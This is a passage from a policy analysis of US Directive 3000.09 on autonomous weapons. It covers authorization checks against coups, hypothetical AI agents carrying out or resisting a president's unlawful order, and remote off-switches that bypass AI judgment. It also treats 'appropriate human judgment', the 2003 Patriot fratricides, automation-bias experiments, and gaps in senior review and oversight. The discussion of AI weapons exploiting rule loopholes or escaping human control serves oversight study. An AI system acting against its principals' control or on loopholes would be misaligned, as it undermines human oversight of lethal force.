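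Because training may fail, the report also proposes limits on how many weapons one person can direct. Junior officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still have to go through human subordinates to use a large force. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only after several senior officials had approved the order. Bigger changes in objectives would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto an unlawful order. More tentatively, the report suggests a rule that autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. It also proposes using several independent suppliers and a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment.

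The limits on control seem more useful for near-term weapons than the demand that AI judge the law, because a control system can count approvals even when the munition is too simple to assess whether a war is legal.

### Three different aims

People who favor an authorization check may want it to stop a hacker, a disobedient captain or a lawless president. Each aim requires a different design, and a check built for one may do nothing for the others.

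| Aim | What the check must establish | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Stop outsiders | The order comes from someone with genuine command credentials | Any order from a real officer |
| Stop subordinates who exceed their authority | The officer's authority covers this target, place and time | Any order from a commander with enough authority |
| Stop an unlawful order from the top | The order is lawful, or enough independent people have approved it | An order based on convincing lies, or one that every approver supports |

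A weapon's control system can stop outsiders without making a legal judgment, because it only has to accept valid credentials and reject forged ones, much as coded locks keep a thief from using a nuclear weapon. Enemy troops who captured a launcher would still lack the credential needed to fire it.

A captain with real credentials might still order an attack that only the combatant commander may approve under the rules of engagement, such as one near a neighboring country's border. To stop him, the system needs the border's location and an up-to-date, machine-readable record of who may approve which attacks. It doesn't need to determine whether the attack is wise or even whether it complies with the law of war.

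Neither design would have stopped the president in the 2032 example. Her credentials were genuine, and nobody in the chain of command outranked her. A better check on the origin of the order would only have given the hacking agents stronger evidence that it was hers. She could have been stopped only if the agents had recognized the order as murder or if the order had required someone else's approval.

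A second approval can block an order only if the leader can't replace whoever withholds it. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. If three officials must approve an order and the President can dismiss all three, the requirement will usefully slow him down and attract attention, but it won't give them a veto.

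Senior review under Directive 3000.09 doesn't directly address any of the three aims. Its anti-tamper and cybersecurity condition comes closest, because a sponsor could partly meet it with a check on the source of orders. The directive doesn't require such a check.

The review could even reward a weapon for obeying a captain who exceeds his authority. One condition is that the weapon's engagements match what commanders and operators intend, and a munition that did exactly what the captain wanted would satisfy it whether or not he had the authority to give the order. The reviewing officials don't have to ask whether the weapon could enforce the rules of engagement.

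The reviewing officials also cannot stop an unlawful order from the President or the Secretary of Defense, because they work for both and have no say over how a leader uses a weapon they have approved.

### A valid order that the weapon rejects

Most officers would probably worry that a weapon with an authorization check might not fire when it should. The enemy can destroy headquarters, jam radios and kill the commander whose approval the weapon needs. The enemy would also have a reason to attack the check itself.

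Because most orders are valid, even a small error rate could block many of them. Suppose a force gives 10,000 orders to attack in a campaign, and two are unauthorized. A check that catches both but wrongly blocks one valid order in 200 would stop about 50 authorized attacks. Few commanders would accept that if the unauthorized orders were minor breaches, but they might if one of those orders would have started a war with a neighboring country.

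One reply is to give permission in advance. A battalion could receive a 48-hour authorization for a certain area and kind of target, and its munitions would not have to contact headquarters before each launch. But a commander who changed his mind might be unable to withdraw the permission from a unit he couldn't reach. Some weapons could do without the check altogether. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles has seconds to respond and would be of little use in a coup, so checking each engagement would add danger for almost no benefit.

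An emergency override is a more doubtful answer. Soldiers cut off from headquarters would need it, but someone staging a coup would also claim an emergency. Forethought concedes that overly cautious rules are burdensome, which makes them easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. A narrow check that rarely gets in the way may therefore last longer than an ambitious one.

### Facts the machine doesn't have

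Whether an attack is lawful often depends on facts the weapon can't determine. A building may be a barracks or a school, and a man running across a field may be attacking or trying to surrender. Knowing more law doesn't supply these facts. O'Keefe and colleagues cite 2023 tests in which language models recalled legal rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Newer models are much better, but even one that knew the law of war perfectly could misidentify a target if its map were out of date.

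The 2032 example is easier than most real cases would be, because the order names the target. A more careful president would tell the agents that the bus was carrying a terrorist leader and attach a forged intelligence file. Human soldiers could fall for that too, which is partly why the duty to disobey covers only clearly illegal orders. But soldiers talk to each other and watch the news, and one of them may notice whose bus it is. A thousand copies of the same software that receive the same file are likely to make the same mistake. Forethought adds that a leader could use his own powerful AI to search systematically for legal arguments that persuade the military's systems, including loopholes that human officers would not take seriously.

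It is usually better for a weapon to check less. The system could verify only that someone with the right authority had approved this kind of attack in this area, and leave people to judge whether the attack is lawful. That check would have caught the captain near the border, but not a commander with full authority who ordered the same attack on false grounds.

### Hiding behind the check

If a control system displays "authorized" and the munition then hits a wedding, the officer who launched it may say the machine cleared the attack. This risk is greater when the system is presented as judging whether an attack is lawful, because "authorized" then looks like legal advice. A system that checks only authority gives the officer less of an excuse, since it confirms only that he was allowed to decide.

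Verifying authorization could also make responsibility clearer. To verify an approval, the system has to identify who gave it, and it can keep a record. Investigators would then have a name and a time, when they might otherwise have only several people's memories of a radio call. The department could state in its rules that passing the check does not excuse anyone from responsibility.

That reply works only if a person gives the approval. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes an inmate by withholding medicine. The inmate can sue a human warden, but if an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the inmate may have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a "person" under the relevant civil rights law. Similarly, if one AI system issued an authorization to another, there could be no officer responsible for it, even with a perfect record.

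### Who holds the keys

Whoever issues the credentials, defines each officer's authority or interprets the rules can decide which weapons work. An off-switch meant to stop a coup could also disable the units resisting one. NSPM-11's rule against suppliers that can disable military AI reflects a related fear.

Forethought's report considers who should settle cases where the rules for AI systems are ambiguous. If the systems follow the intent of the people who wrote their rules, those people gain power, and if the systems defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they interpret the rules for themselves, someone may find a loophole. The report doesn't resolve this, but it recommends testing the rules against as many strange cases as possible before deployment. Splitting the keys used to authorize orders among several offices would also help, though each additional office would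 make a valid order more likely to arrive late.

The Moscow coup shows a drawback of a strict check. On its first day, several tank crews changed sides and took up positions to defend the parliament building. The defense minister was one of the plotters, so if the tanks had needed authorization from his ministry to fire, the crews could still have refused to attack but could not have used their guns to defend anyone. A check that applied only to autonomous modes would let crews resist in this way under manual control, but it would also let a disobedient crew misuse the weapon by hand, as crews can now.

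## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

A weapon that checked an officer's authority would confirm that he was allowed to order an attack, but he could still give the order without thinking. The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase sounds vague, but it comes with several requirements that engineers can test. Those requirements concern whether the weapon lets people exercise judgment, and people don't always do so even when it does.

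### A duty on designers

Paragraph 1.2.a of the directive requires the Department of Defense to design weapons that "allow" appropriate levels of human judgment. If a control screen gives an operator the relevant facts, enough time and a clear way to decline, the designer has met this requirement. An operator who then approves every target without looking does not make the design unlawful.

Other clauses apply to people. The military departments must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and anyone who uses a covered weapon must do so with appropriate care. The directive comes closest to ordering people to exercise judgment in the AI ethical principles, under which personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they develop and use AI. That principle doesn't apply to a weapon with simple, conventional software.

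The phrase also doesn't specify who must exercise judgment. It refers to "commanders and operators" together, so a commander might exercise most of the judgment when setting the area and the rules, leaving little for the operator who launches the weapon. It also doesn't require the person exercising judgment to have authority over the attack.

The requirements attached to the phrase vary in how well a test can settle them.

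| Requirement | Can engineers test it? | What a test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the engagement within limits of time and area | Yes, by flying the weapon repeatedly and counting violations | Whether the officer chose sensible limits |
| Otherwise end the engagement or get more operator input | Mostly, by jamming the link or moving the target | Whether the weapon will recognize every situation in which it should stop |
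| Make the interface readily understandable and show the system's status | Yes, by asking trained operators what the weapon is doing and what they must do | Whether they will read it correctly when frightened or tired |
| Give clear procedures for turning functions on and off | Yes, by timing operators as they follow them | Whether an operator will realize in time that he should |
| Use technology and data that relevant staff can audit and explain | Partly, by reconstructing past engagements | Whether the explanation gives the real cause |
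| Allow an appropriate level of human judgment | Not directly, because the directive gives no measure | What level is appropriate |

Two of these requirements are weaker than they sound. A munition that has lost its data link can't contact an operator, so it must end the engagement by itself. The rule on turning functions off requires clear procedures but not a way to recall a munition in flight, so a switch that works only before launch might satisfy it.

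The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI, and works with the chief digital and AI officer on similar requirements for the AI principles. The directive doesn't specifically ask either official for a way to measure human judgment. Before the weapon is fielded, the approving officials must still verify that demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface and its training allow that judgment.

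A sponsor could test operators' judgment during an exercise by inserting false targets into the weapon's recommendations and counting how many the operators reject. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto security staff's X-ray displays. But the directive doesn't require such a test, and a sponsor might just show officials the control screen instead.

### How the United States explains "appropriate"

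The government has explained the phrase mostly to foreign diplomats. Since 2014, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Many delegations wanted to build the talks around "meaningful human control".

In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, the American delegation's opening statement in April 2016, Meier called "meaningful human control" subjective and hard to understand. His better argument was that people influence what a weapon does throughout its development and use, so a standard limited to the moment of attack misses much of their influence. He thought "appropriate levels of human judgment" captured that influence better.

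The fullest official account is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the same talks. It calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is more appropriate. For example, the Phalanx gun can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a sailor aiming by hand, so insisting on manual aim would only endanger the ship.

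Judgment also differs from control, and the United States gave two examples. In the first, an operator who controls every part of a weapon but presses a button by reflex whenever it recommends a strike exercises "little, if any, judgment". In the second, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and then hands it back, so the pilot briefly loses control but the aircraft still does what he wants.

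The button example is persuasive, and it is awkward for the department because its spokesmen tend to answer criticism by saying that a human is in the loop, which is also true of the man pressing the button. The aircraft example proves less. Practically every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground, so engineers can safely automate that, whereas two competent commanders may disagree about whether to attack a particular convoy.

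An American paper of November 2017 on Department of Defense policy adds the legal reasoning. The law of war places its duties on people, so the person using a munition, not the munition itself, must judge whether the target is lawful and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The law judges that person on what they knew at the time, and a malfunction alone isn't a violation, even if it kills civilians.

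On this account, an officer who launches an autonomous munition is largely predicting what it will do, which is why the American papers emphasize testing and training so heavily. A badly tested weapon therefore undermines the officer's judgment, even if it has many manual controls.

The flexibility makes the standard hard to violate. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that publishes reports on the talks, objected in 2016 that the United States had not made clear how much judgment an individual attack requires. The 2018 paper didn't really answer this. It gives several examples of acceptable automation and one of an operator behaving badly, but describes no design that would allow too little judgment.

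### What "meaningful human control" adds

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the 2016 meeting that decisions to kill and destroy are a human responsibility, a position stated in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2016). In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), the ICRC said that people must keep control over both the weapon and the use of force, for ethical as well as legal reasons, and urged states to set limits on autonomy.

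The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that leave people without meaningful control over the "critical functions" of identifying a target, selecting it and using force against it. Speaking for the campaign in *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, Wareham (2018) wanted states to agree on an acceptable level of human control and prohibit any weapon that falls below it.

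The campaigners' standard of "meaningful human control" differs from the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" mainly in the noun and in the consequence of failing it. "Meaningful" is about as vague as "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2018) observed that states had attached several qualifiers to "control", including "appropriate", to emphasize that the control should not be illusory. A person can exercise judgment hours before an attack, but "control" suggests that they can still affect it. A weapon that fails the campaigners' standard would be illegal, while one that fails the American standard breaches an internal policy.

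The United States replied in 2018 that a general standard would be uninformative because control systems differ so much between weapons, and that existing treaties on conventional weapons contain no such standard. It regards control as a means of protecting civilians, not as an end in itself. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the Red Cross's position. If the ability to stop an attack often protects civilians, there is a case for requiring it even though it is only a means.

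The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of roboticists and other scholars, objected to loose language on its own side too. ICRAC (2018) welcomed a move away from "broad, brush-stroke terms", including "in-the-loop", "human oversight" and "appropriate human judgement". It preferred the Red Cross's focus on critical functions, which at least gives lawyers and engineers an identifiable step to examine.

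### A munition released against tanks for one hour

Suppose reconnaissance finds enemy tanks in a square three kilometers on each side. An officer releases a munition that will search the square for up to an hour and attack any tank it recognizes. He has chosen a type of vehicle rather than a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous and needs senior review. The United States (2020) has publicly described this kind of use, in which the weapon engages specific targets the commander didn't know of when he activated it.

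Under the directive, the officer exercises his judgment mainly before the release. He considers what else is in the square, how the munition performed in tests and whether an hour is too long. The design must keep the munition within the square and the hour, or make it stop. If he does this and the design works, he has probably exercised an appropriate level of judgment in the American sense, even though he never sees the tank that the munition destroys.

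The directive requires a weapon's limits on area and time to match what "commander and operator" intend, so they are only as tight as the commander makes them. A weapon that searches 900 square kilometers for six hours is within its limits if the commander intended that search. The reviewing officials could refuse to approve a munition for such a mission, but the directive sets no maximum area or duration.

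Twenty minutes after the munition is released, the two sides agree on a ceasefire. The 2018 working paper treats an attack after a ceasefire as potentially unintended, even if the commander had authorized the target. But the munition is still within its one-hour limit and cannot detect the ceasefire. Someone can call off the attack if the munition has a working data link. Otherwise, the only protection is the time limit the officer chose before the release, when he may have had no reason to expect a ceasefire.

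The 2018 U.S. paper likens a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex to artillery fire on the same place, because the whole area is a lawful target. The case is harder for farmland with a few tanks on it, where that is not true of the whole area. The paper also approves of sensors that look for signals specific to military equipment, such as the emissions of an enemy radar. A tank has a distinctive shape, but it is easier to confuse with a civilian object than a military radar is.

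The paper's closest precedent is the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that can find and attack categories of target by itself. Its submunitions search a small patch of ground as they fall, so the officer's information is only slightly out of date when they strike. With an hour's delay, the officer might not know that a family had driven a tractor into the search area.

The standard of meaningful human control can be strict or flexible. If it requires a person to identify and select each target, the munition fails the standard in any terrain. It could pass only if an operator confirmed each tank, which would make it semi-autonomous. The Red Cross took a more flexible view in its 2021 recommendations. For autonomous weapons that don't target people, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also proposed restricting where they can be used, for example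 to places without civilians, and requiring supervision by someone who can intervene in time.

| Version of the one-hour attack | Appropriate human judgment | Human control over each target | Human control through limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-kilometer square of empty desert, with a link that lets an operator stop the munition | Probably met | Not met | Probably met |
| The same desert, with no link after launch | Probably met | Not met | Doubtful, because nobody can intervene |
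| Thirty-kilometer square containing farms and villages, with no link | Doubtful, but no fixed limit rules it out | Not met | Not met |

The flexible version of human control and the American standard give the same result in the first case and raise many of the same questions about the others. In practice, they differ mostly on whether the limits should be fixed in advance and whether someone must be able to intervene. A treaty or a more exact directive could settle both questions.

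### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Both standards assume that a person who has the chance to think will do so. The best-known American test of that assumption came early in the invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado that its software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Both crew members died. On 2 April, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

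The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss, which published its findings in 2004, identified several causes. The Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, and the Patriot battery lacked its normal communications with other units. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but they had learned to recognize generic threats rather than false alarms.

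The Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which a slow crew would be killed, but much less sense over Iraq, where friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

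Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the cascade, and an organizational habit of relying on automated settings contributed to it. The American delegation drew a narrower lesson in its 2018 paper, stressing operator error and the value of better training. Better training would have helped, but operators who trusted the software were doing what the Army had trained them to do. The Army had also left too many decisions to the machine.

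Paragraph 1.2.a, including its rules on interfaces and realistic tests, would apply to a Patriot battery today. But a supervised battery that protects a base from missiles falls within a defensive exemption from senior review, so the three officials wouldn't normally ask whether its operators had come to trust it too much.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's output automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Until recently, most research on both came from fields such as medicine and aviation, and little concerned weapons.

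To study the problem in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants classified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, each partly hidden, under a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

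In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The other rounds had no advice. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the experimenters told participants that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. They randomized the type of adviser, the description of its training and whether the advice was correct.

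Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that people with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice. The chance was 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

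People who did well in practice were also less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those with a perfect practice score did so about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to welcome help. The study shows what makes people more willing to follow a machine, but it is less direct evidence of how often that willingness leads to mistakes.

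In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group.

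Those percentages understate the problem. The number of trials in the calculation suggests that they include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no bad advice to follow. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that 8.3 percent of cadets' answers and 18.2 percent of the public's followed that advice. The cadets still did much better, but they followed roughly one wrong recommendation in 12.

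The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure is harder to interpret because it appears to count people who had already given the right answer and kept it, which is hardly aversion. The researchers caution that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

They think military education may explain the cadets' advantage but don't claim to have proved it. The cadets had also volunteered, knew more about AI and scored 77 percent in practice, compared with the public's 52 percent. They took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common. Horowitz had run the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so the finding that officers can learn to use such tools well fits a position he already held. The finding is still worth considering, but his earlier position is a reason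 for other researchers to repeat the experiment.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when told that its testing was unfinished. This is sensible if the testing was good, but in the experiment the described testing was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, because the designers had chosen correct and incorrect advice at random. If senior reviewers approve a weapon on thin evidence, their approval could make operators less likely to question it.

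Neither experiment reproduces the hardest conditions. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them more independent than an operator who sees the machine's conclusion first. No lives were at stake, and the design couldn't detect cases where people fail to act because a machine gave no warning. An earlier research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. A better targeting system may therefore produce fewer errors overall but leave its operators less able to catch those that remain.

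More human control isn't always the remedy. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, who controlled the decision to fire, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

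US military doctrine now anticipates a smaller role for people in starting attacks. In April 2026, the Joint Staff approved a revised version of joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg News, which reviewed the unpublished text, reported that a new chapter on the future describes moving from systems in which a person starts an action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

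The document also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Under the document, commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement.

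A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg News that the revision came from a comprehensive, multiyear process that drew on exercises and wargames. The spokesperson called the changes significant and pointed to new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official said separately that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

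The official was describing the present and the chapter mostly describes a possible future, so the two don't strictly conflict. Still, monitoring actions that AI has started is a different job from starting them. The monitor must notice that something is wrong and interrupt it, often within seconds, and the Patriot crews show how difficult that can be. For a weapon, moving the person from starting actions to monitoring them could also trigger senior review, and doctrine can't remove that requirement.

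### Software that only recommends targets

The requirement doesn't cover most of the AI that American commanders use to choose targets today. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses image recognition to help staff find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days.

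The directive excludes anything that isn't a weapon system, which arguably includes software that only lists targets for an officer, as in the earlier example of the ranked buildings. Its standards for design and testing apply to the missile the officer sends, but not to the program that suggested the target.

A lawyer could argue that some of these programs are part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as a weapon together with "all related equipment" and other things it needs to be self-sufficient. If a launcher couldn't fire without a particular targeting program, that program would look like part of the weapon system. General-purpose software such as Maven is harder to include because it serves many weapons that can each work without it.

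Which rules apply depends on where engineers install the software. If a contractor builds a recommendation program into a launcher, the interface must make clear what the system is doing, and the department must test it against decoys and other enemy tricks. Those rules arguably don't apply to the same program on a headquarters server. The law of war and the department's AI principles still do, but neither requires that particular set of tests.

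This exclusion made more sense when targeting software mainly displayed information. Staff who must approve hundreds of AI recommendations a day can end up approving them by reflex, especially if the recommendations are usually right. Commanders can create the same problem by order. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organization, not from any individual's bias.

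Software can also help people judge. Targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg News that an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. Such a check might catch a school that a military database still lists as a barracks. But the directive doesn't require one, and it doesn't require the department to find out how often officers who use a recommendation program notice its errors.

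## How binding the directive has been

The Defense Department doesn't appear to have published a list of the weapons it approved, rejected or exempted from senior review. To judge how binding the directive has been, outsiders have to rely on a few statements to reporters, one audit of a related subject and some recent laws whose results go to congressional committees.

### What officials have said since 2019

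The clearest official statement, and one of the oldest, dates from March 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review" up to that point. The outlet repeated the statement in its coverage of the 2023 revision, which can make it look newer than it is. The directive was more than six years old by then, in March 2019, so the full procedure apparently went unused for that whole period. This doesn't mean anyone had ignored it, because a weapon covered by an exemption was not "required" to undergo senior review.

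The Congressional Research Service published the first edition of its primer on autonomous weapons the same month. Human Rights Watch quotes an edition updated in November 2022, which said that because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons, "no weapon system is known to have gone through the senior level review process". This is weaker evidence than the spokesperson's statement, because the spokesperson could ask the offices that run the review, while the primer reported only that nothing had become public. Michael Horowitz also said before the 2023 revision that nobody had yet triggered the full review.

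The department then stopped saying whether it had reviewed any weapons. On 30 January 2023, five days after the directive was reissued, a Pentagon official briefed civil society groups, and someone asked whether any weapon had gone through review under the 2012 text. He replied that he couldn't comment on individual weapons, which was odd because answering "none" would not have identified one. The department could hardly have completed a review under the new text in five days, so it had more likely changed what it was willing to tell outsiders.

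Reporters had no more success that year. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, a department spokesperson said in September that it was always evaluating potential systems to see which reviews they needed, but declined to discuss any of them. The spokesperson had nothing to add when asked whether silence was official policy.

At a technology conference in August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", and indicated that the details were classified. The official added that the department was putting the new version's rigor into practice. This is the strongest public sign that anyone has used senior review, but the source is anonymous, and "started" could mean anything from a first meeting of the working group to a munition awaiting three signatures.

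No official appears to have publicly confirmed a completed review or a waiver since then. The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service primer replaces the old sentence about reviews with a statement that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing, or has developed, lethal autonomous weapons. A careful editor would have removed the old sentence once the department stopped repeating its denial, so the deletion isn't evidence that a review took place.

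NDTV reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had given an assurance that its AI doesn't select targets by itself, but this doesn't settle the matter either. The Phalanx gun can already select targets by itself, so the Pentagon must be leaving out conventional software or claiming something narrower than it seems to. Officials could also have approved a weapon that no unit has yet used.

### Why there is so little to see

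Perhaps no weapon has needed the review. That explanation was good in 2019 and still plausible in 2023. The experimental programs that Breaking Defense named that year were the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly with crewed fighters, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships. The explanation becomes less convincing as money moves from experiments to purchases. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, among the projects that could eventually become fully autonomous weapons. But a large budget request doesn't prove that any particular program has reached formal development, and much of the money may go to drones whose operators choose the targets.

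Exemptions probably limit the directive's reach a good deal, because they cover supervised defensive weapons such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but militaries field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If a drone's software could choose a tank as a target but the unit's orders require an operator to choose it, the sponsor has a strong incentive to call the drone semi-autonomous and avoid six approvals.

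The semi-autonomous exemption from senior review doesn't cover a weapon with a mode intended for autonomous use. If the manufacturer delivers such a mode and the Army tells its soldiers to leave it off, someone has to decide whether the mode still counts as intended for autonomous use. Since 2023 the sponsor should record that decision in a written determination, but these documents are internal, so nobody outside can check whether they are right or whether sponsors write them at all. Critics have raised a similar concern about early armed drones, complaining that they escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

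Breaking Defense noted that waivers could also explain the 2019 statement, but that seems less likely. A weapon needs a waiver only if the rules require a review, so a spokesperson who knew of a waiver would have been giving a badly misleading answer. There is no public evidence about whether waivers were issued in later years. The Deputy Secretary could have issued one in 2024 without any legal duty to notify Congress promptly, and the directive doesn't require waivers to be published.

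Secrecy explains why the department refuses to comment. If it always refuses, its refusals don't indicate whether it has conducted no reviews or twenty. The change from a denial in 2019 to a refusal might be informative, though. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer sees a one in three chance that some weapon has entered review. Suppose also that the department would always refuse to comment if a weapon had entered review, and otherwise would refuse half the time and repeat the denial half the time. A refusal should then raise the observer's estimate to one in two.

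That calculation fails if the department adopted a blanket rule against commenting, because it would then decline to comment just as often if nothing were under review. DefenseScoop's account suggests something close to such a rule. The rule would also be sensible, because if officials denied that some weapons were under review and declined to comment on others, reporters would soon work out which weapons were under review.

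Unfinished programs and exemptions are enough to explain the lack of reviews before 2019 without assuming hidden waivers. Based on one anonymous official's account, it is somewhat more likely than not that at least one weapon entered the review process after August 2023. It is unknown whether any weapon was then approved or refused.

### The audit of October 2026

The closest thing to an independent look inside the department is a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published on 14 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the study originated in the Senate report accompanying the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2025. The GAO examined how the department applies its six responsible AI tenets but did not examine senior review, so its findings can't show whether any weapon went through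 that process or should have.

The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected projects, out of more than 300 that the Pentagon is building with AI. Some of the ten automatically identify targets, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. KJZZ, which carried National Public Radio's story on the study, gives the main answers:

- six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment
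- four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets
- three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

Most of the officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that some projects were at an early stage.

A team that has looked for risks and found some is probably in better shape than one that hasn't looked, so the answer about risks is not bad news in itself. The four misaligned projects are more troubling, because contractors build what the requirements describe, and changing requirements late is expensive. Still, the four-in-ten figure can't be generalized to all of the Pentagon's AI, because the GAO did not choose the projects at random, and ten would be a small sample even if it had.

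The monitoring answers are the most relevant to the directive. Before an autonomous weapon in senior review is fielded, the officials must verify that the department will monitor changes in its environment, data and use. A project manager who doesn't know whether monitoring will happen could not yet meet that condition. But the press accounts don't identify the three projects, which may be surveillance tools the directive doesn't cover, or weapons years from fielding.

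Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway were still incomplete in April 2026. The strategy dates from June 2022, and the directive requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with it before they can be approved. The three senior officials who review a weapon could therefore be checking it against a strategy that the department has only partly carried out. The effect on a review depends on which efforts are incomplete. An unfinished course for procurement staff would do little harm, but an unfinished method for testing target recognition would leave the officials with less evidence for their decision.

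The office that promotes the tenets had only three of its ten posts filled in February 2026. It is part of the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), and officials attributed the stalled hiring to the CDAO's reorganization after the CDAO moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The move could bring AI expertise closer to the review. It also means that the chief digital and AI officer, who has a separate representative on the working group, now answers to someone who approves the weapons.

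The GAO also found that a council meant to coordinate responsible AI across the department had stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials told the auditors they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that they thought more collaboration could have eased. The council still had no charter, and the GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

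The Autonomous Weapon System Working Group has a firmer basis than the council, because the directive itself creates it and lists its members. But the council's history shows that an internal safeguard can stop working for most of a year without anyone deciding to abolish it. The directive sets no public schedule for the working group, and outsiders would have no obvious way to notice if it stopped meeting.

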